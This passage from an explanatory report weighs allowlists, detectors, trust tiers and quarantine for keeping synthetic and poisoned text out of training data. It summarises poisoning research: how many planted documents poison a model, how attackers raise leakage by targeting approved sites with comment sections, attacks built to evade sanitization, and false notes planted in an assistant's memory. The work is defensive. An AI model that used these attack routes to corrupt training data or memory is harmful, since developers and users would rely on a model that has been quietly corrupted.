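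The checker doesn't have to be perfect. Feng and colleagues work out how good it must be for questions with two possible answers. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are wrong, φ the share of right answers that the checker keeps, and ψ the share of wrong answers that it keeps. The new model learns the right rule if right answers outnumber wrong ones after checking:

(1 − p) × φ > p × ψ

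This is the same as requiring that:

p < 1 ÷ (1 + ψ/φ)

The right-hand side is called the breakdown point. Suppose a generator is wrong 80% of the time, and the checker keeps 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it keeps 180 right ones and 80 wrong ones. The breakdown point is 0.9, which is above the generator's error rate of 0.8, so the new model can still learn the rule. With no checking, the breakdown point is 0.5.

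The theorem assumes unlimited data and only two possible answers, so all wrong answers to a question are the same. Real mistakes are more varied. In the eigenvalue experiment, the new model began to beat the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, which corresponds to a checker that keeps every right answer and just over half of the wrong ones.

Feng and colleagues then tried news summaries, which have no single right answer. They trained Llama 2 on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, and had it summarise all the articles. They tried three ways of choosing which of its summaries to train on:

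- Choosing the summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones worked best. Training on the top eighth gave better results than training on all the professional summaries.
- Letting Llama 2 choose the summaries it found most predictable also produced a model better than the generator.
- Letting Llama 3 choose in the same way worked about as well as choosing at random, although Llama 3 was the better summariser.

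The first result is less useful than it looks because it needed a professional summary of every article, which is the work synthetic data is supposed to save. The team also judged the final models by the same word-matching score. The result for Llama 3 matters more in practice, because a developer might well assume a stronger model is a better checker. Feng and colleagues recommend estimating the breakdown point before training, but that requires some answers already known to be right.

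In 2026, Van Oort and colleagues accepted synthetic text only if its facts came from a source they could trace and lawfully use, such as a translated transcript or a Wikidata entry. They rejected text that a model had written from a prompt alone. A rule requiring human origin would also have rejected the text they accepted, because a model had worded it.

### Where checking is cheap

Checking works best in mathematics and programming, where software can do it. A proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, and tests run code and compare its results with the expected ones. Feng and colleagues cite projects that discarded generated code if it failed, or checked solutions to Olympiad geometry problems with a logic program. Requiring such data to come from humans would exclude correct proofs by models and admit faulty ones by people.

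Correct items can still be poisoned. A program might pass twenty tests for sorting names correctly and also contain a line that copies passwords when it receives one particular name. Correctness does not protect against subliminal learning either. A developer may therefore want to know which model produced an answer even after a checker has confirmed it is correct.

Most writing is hard to check. No program can determine whether advice on pruning apple trees is sound or an account of a strike is fair, so a developer would have to pay an expert or rely on another model. Llama 3's failure shows that a capable model may be a poor judge. Checking articles one at a time also doesn't make the data more varied, because a thousand correct articles from one chatbot might all recommend the same way of pruning.

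Human origin still has some value for this kind of writing, even though people make mistakes. The gardener may have written down what happened to her own trees after a late frost, and that information would not be available to a model unless somebody had recorded it.

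## When does authentication beat detection?

An allowlist produces a cleaner dataset than a detector if it separates good items from bad more accurately, but it usually excludes far more good items. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much data the developer needs and whether someone is trying to insert bad items.

### A small model of both policies

Let p be the share of incoming items that are bad. A detector catches a share s of the bad items and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones. After the developer deletes everything it flags, the bad share of what remains is:

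contamination after a detector = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

An allowlist admits a share L of the bad items (its leakage) and a share c of the good ones (its coverage), which leaves:

contamination after an allowlist = pL ÷ [pL + (1 − p)c]

The two are easier to compare as odds, the number of bad items for each good one. The odds start at p ÷ (1 − p). The detector multiplies them by (1 − s) ÷ (1 − f), and the allowlist multiplies them by L ÷ c. The allowlist's dataset is therefore purer exactly when:

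L ÷ c < (1 − s) ÷ (1 − f)

The contaminated share p cancels out, so more contamination on the web doesn't favour either policy. Coverage matters a lot, because an allowlist that admits one good item in twenty can beat the detector only if it admits bad items at less than about a twentieth of the rate at which the detector misses them.

As an illustration, let 35% of incoming pages be synthetic, and let the detector catch 90% of them and flag 0.5% of human pages. A 90% catch rate is about what the best detectors managed in Epoch AI's test when a chatbot imitated a particular writer. The allowlist covers 5% of human pages, with a leakage of either 0.1% or 1%. These coverage and leakage figures are assumptions, because nobody seems to have measured either for an allowlist of human writing. Out of 100,000 incoming pages:

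| Policy | Human pages kept, of 65,000 | Synthetic pages kept, of 35,000 | Synthetic share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 64,675 | 3,500 | 5.1% |
| Allowlist, L = 0.001 | 3,250 | 35 | 1.1% |
| Allowlist, L = 0.01 | 3,250 | 350 | 9.7% |

Both allowlists lose 95% of the human text, and the one with more leakage also produces a more contaminated dataset than the detector does. An allowlist and the detector produce equally contaminated datasets when leakage is about 0.5%.

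Pew's page counts offer a rough check on the assumptions. If its detector classified the pages correctly, a list of .edu and .gov sites has a coverage of about 4.9% and a leakage of about 0.5%, which is almost exactly break-even. The best detectors catch at least 99% of plainly prompted chatbot text. At that rate, detection would leave a synthetic share of only about 0.5% and beat both allowlists.

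### Counting poison

For poison, the number of bad items that get through usually matters more than their share. If an attacker plants 10,000 items, the detector passes 1,000 of them, the stricter allowlist 10 and the leakier one 100. Only the detector lets through the 250 that were enough to poison a model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The leakier allowlist lost to the detector on purity but beats it here, because this number doesn't depend on how many good items get in. On this measure, an allowlist wins whenever L is smaller than 1 − s.

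But this treats s and L as fixed, and an attacker can change both. Leakage may be 0.1% when an attacker posts on sites at random, but it would be higher if the attacker sought out approved sites with open comment sections.

Graf and colleagues' figures show how much an attacker gains by choosing which pages to target. Only 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. In their simulation, text extraction kept 72% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments survived cleaning. At these rates, an attacker would need about 186,000 attempts to get 250 documents in by trying pages at random, but about 6,300 by trying only pages with comments.

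The cleaning steps barely distinguished poison from ordinary comments, since 7.2% of pages with their original comments survived. In the model's terms, (1 − s) ÷ (1 − f) was about 0.76, where 1 would mean no discrimination. Graf and colleagues also tested using a model to rewrite the text before training, as some developers do. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the planted false beliefs.

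Attackers can also lower s by designing poison around the detector. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks built to get past defenses that remove unusual training examples. With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%. Many earlier attacks, which were not designed to evade these defenses, failed against them. A catch rate measured on those earlier attacks would have made the defenses look much safer than they were.

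### Rare attacks and false alarms

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson described a related problem for software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records, so that only one record in 50,000 is part of an attack. Even if the software caught every attack, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and the person on duty would soon stop checking them. In the published tests he reviewed, several systems had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high.

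A detector's flags are much less reliable for poisoned documents than for synthetic text, because poisoned documents are much rarer. In the illustration, the detector flags 31,500 synthetic pages and 325 human ones, so 99% of its flags are right. If a detector with the same error rates looked for 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, it would flag 225 of them along with 1.3 million good documents, so only about one flag in 5,800 would be right.

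Axelsson's argument is weaker for training data because a developer can delete everything the detector flags and lose only 0.5% of the good text, whereas his security officer had to investigate every alarm. The argument applies in full when a person has to investigate the flags, for example to find out who planted the poison or decide whether to drop a publisher.

Axelsson also pointed out that when attacks are rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, no matter how poor the detector is. A supplier could therefore truthfully describe 260 million documents as more than 99.99% clean even if 1,000 of them were poisoned.

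Refusal by an allowlist is even weaker evidence that a page is synthetic than a flag from a poor detector. In the illustration, 36% of the pages that the stricter allowlist refuses are synthetic, compared with 35% of all incoming pages. A developer therefore can't assume that refused pages are bad, which is a reason to find another use for them.

### Trust tiers

Discarding 95% of human text may hurt model performance more as computing power grows. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of that sample, the strictest of which kept 2.1%. The smallest model did better on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the full sample after enough passes through it. Large models also benefited from extra documents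 whose words the team had shuffled.

The sample predates 2023, so it contains little chatbot text. Mohri and colleagues also accept that someone could construct harmful data, such as false statements that look like good writing.

Their result favours trust tiers, in which a developer keeps unverified text but treats it differently from verified text. Drayson and colleagues did something similar by sampling likely human text more often, although they relied on a detector's score. A developer can also put a label at the start of each document. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes labels that give the content type, language, domain and source.

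Models can learn from such labels which sources to rely on. In an experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), junk made up seven eighths of the training text. The model stored much more knowledge when every useful document began with a special marker, although nobody told it what the marker meant. *Taken out of context* (2023) gave models conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented news outlets, along with examples that mostly agreed with one of them. The models learned to give the more reliable outlet's answers.

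A label of "verified" or "unverified" may be too coarse to help. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models trained with each page's web address or a detailed quality score needed 60 billion tokens to match a model trained on 100 billion without labels. Coarser labels made no noticeable difference. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can make a model worse at some tasks, because it gets less practice at inferring the kind of text from a short passage. None of these experiments included an attacker, and poison planted on a trusted site would carry the trusted label.

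Developers might also want to rank synthetic text by its source. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) had a model write 160 passages about financial risk, kept 80 for further training, and repeated this three times. The passages were chosen by a source classifier's confidence, by how predictable they were to a separate model, or at random. The models deteriorated at about the same rate under all three methods, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference.

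The classifier in that experiment judged the source from the text. Such classifiers identified the right model 98.7% of the time on the original text, but only 29% of the time after another model had rewritten it in a different style. A developer who wants to set tiers by which model wrote a text would need records of origin.

### When trust outweighs relevance

The closest thing to a direct comparison of detection and trust tiers comes from tests of AI assistants that keep notes between conversations. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added 360 plainly worded false statements to such an assistant's memory, about 1.2% of its contents. For example, one false statement was that a user had 15 playlists, when the true number was 20. The assistant's accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%. A content screen that had caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test blocked none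 of the 360 statements, because nothing about them was suspicious except that they were false.

The memory also ranked each note by adding its relevance score to a trust score for the channel it came through. With the default settings, a trusted note could overcome a relevance gap of up to 0.175. The false notes copied the wording of the questions, which gave them a lead of 0.32, so the ranking hardly helped and accuracy was 32%. Giving trust more weight raised the limit to 0.544 and accuracy to 48%.

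Karunanidhi then removed the false notes and marked the notes containing the right answers as untrusted. The heavier weighting, which was supposed to favor trusted notes, acted as a strict allowlist, and the assistant never retrieved the notes with the right answers. Accuracy fell from 86% to 4%, with the assistant mostly replying that it didn't know.

Karunanidhi, who works for the company that makes the memory system, proposes a quota instead. Untrusted notes could fill only a limited part of what the assistant retrieves, but trusted notes could never crowd them out completely. Nobody has tested this yet. For training data, a cap on the unverified share would limit accidental contamination, but 250 poisoned documents could easily fit under it.

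### Quarantine for unknown items

A developer can also put unknown items on what Sedgewick and colleagues call a graylist and wait for more information. Software developers have begun to build this wait into their tools. GitHub announced in July 2026 that Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates to the packages a project uses, now waits until a release is three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

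The evidence for waiting comes from past attacks. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 well-known incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that a wait could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a smaller count in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. GitHub acknowledges that a delay does little against slow attacks.

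*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that waiting to install a new release works only because other people install it first and get hacked. A poisoned article doesn't harm its readers, so the first warning would have to come from another developer who had trained a model on it, probably much later than three days.

Quarantine should work better where people already correct the data, as Wikipedia's volunteers do. It could also help with synthetic text, because a developer can hold a doubtful page and test it again with a newer detector. The only evidence on how well quarantine protects training data seems to be Carlini and colleagues' calculations for Wikipedia. Developers would probably want to exempt news from quarantine, as GitHub exempts security fixes, but this would give attackers a reason to disguise poisoned data as news.

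### Detection within approved sources

A developer can also run a detector on everything an allowlist admits. If the two make their mistakes independently, their effects on the odds that a page is synthetic multiply. In the illustration, the leakier allowlist admits 350 synthetic pages and 3,250 human ones. The detector would remove 315 of the synthetic pages and about 16 of the human ones, cutting contamination from 9.7% to 1.1%. Adding the detector therefore reduces contamination about as much as cutting the allowlist's leakage tenfold, and is probably much easier.

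The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. A freelancer who gets chatbot text past a magazine's editor has probably made it sound like the magazine, and detectors are worst at catching imitations. The four chest X-rays described earlier seem to be the only test of this combination.

Developers can also use a small authenticated dataset to judge a large unverified one. *FLTrust* (2020) did this for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data, with a trusted set of only 100 examples by default. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, use a similar method:

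1. Each participant proposes a change to the model, based on its own data.
2. The server works out what change its trusted examples call for.
3. It gives more weight to proposals that point in the same direction and ignores those that point the opposite way.

When 60% of participants were malicious, the model reached 91.3% accuracy with 1,500 trusted images, compared with 60.9% when trained on those images alone. With 100 trusted images, the figures were 89.4% and 28.7%. The unverified data was therefore worth keeping, even though most of the participants supplying it were malicious. But the trusted images had to include every category the model was learning to recognise.

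*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares each training image with a few that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. Against three kinds of attack on a standard image dataset, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2% of the data. It needs some confirmed examples of the poison, which a developer who doesn't know about an attack won't have. The spread of clean examples across categories also mattered more than their number. If the same is true of text, a trusted set of patents and council papers would be a poor standard for judging articles about apple trees.

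All three methods were tested on comparatively small machine-learning models, so they may not carry over to the text that large language models train on.

### Strict admission for small datasets

A trusted set can help only if it really is clean. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, slipped bad examples into the trusted sets that several defences for image classifiers rely on:

| Purpose of the trusted set | Bad examples added | Effect |
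|---|---|---|
| Detecting poisoned images | 1 in 100 | Share caught fell from 99.95% to 3.11% |
| Removing a backdoor | 8 in 1,000 | Attack success rose from 12.6% to 81.8% |
| Training despite wrong labels | 20 in 100 | Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 81.8% |

Inspecting each item may not be enough to keep such a set clean. Han and colleagues report that 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the images that an attacker had subtly altered without changing the label. For this kind of poison, an image's source is much better evidence than a person's opinion of the image.

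Low coverage matters much less when the developer needs only a small dataset. Zeng and colleagues note that a clean set of less than 1% of the training data can be enough for an effective defence. In the illustration, an allowlist that excludes 95% of human-written pages still admits 3,250, which is plenty for a test set of 500 questions. That test set could still be biased, because questions from a few approved publishers may cover a narrow range of subjects.

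However, leakage matters more. If 1.1% of items are bad, as with the stricter allowlist, a set of 500 contains five or six bad ones, a higher proportion than the eight in 1,000 that ruined one of the defences Zeng and colleagues tested. A developer would therefore need further evidence for each item, such as a second independent source or an expert's check of the answer. At five minutes each, 500 checks take about 42 hours, which a developer can easily spare.

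No study seems to directly compare strict admission with detection for ratings or test sets. The nearest evidence comes from the experiments on trusted image sets. A few wrong ratings may do less damage than a few poisoned images did in those experiments, because training averages over many raters.
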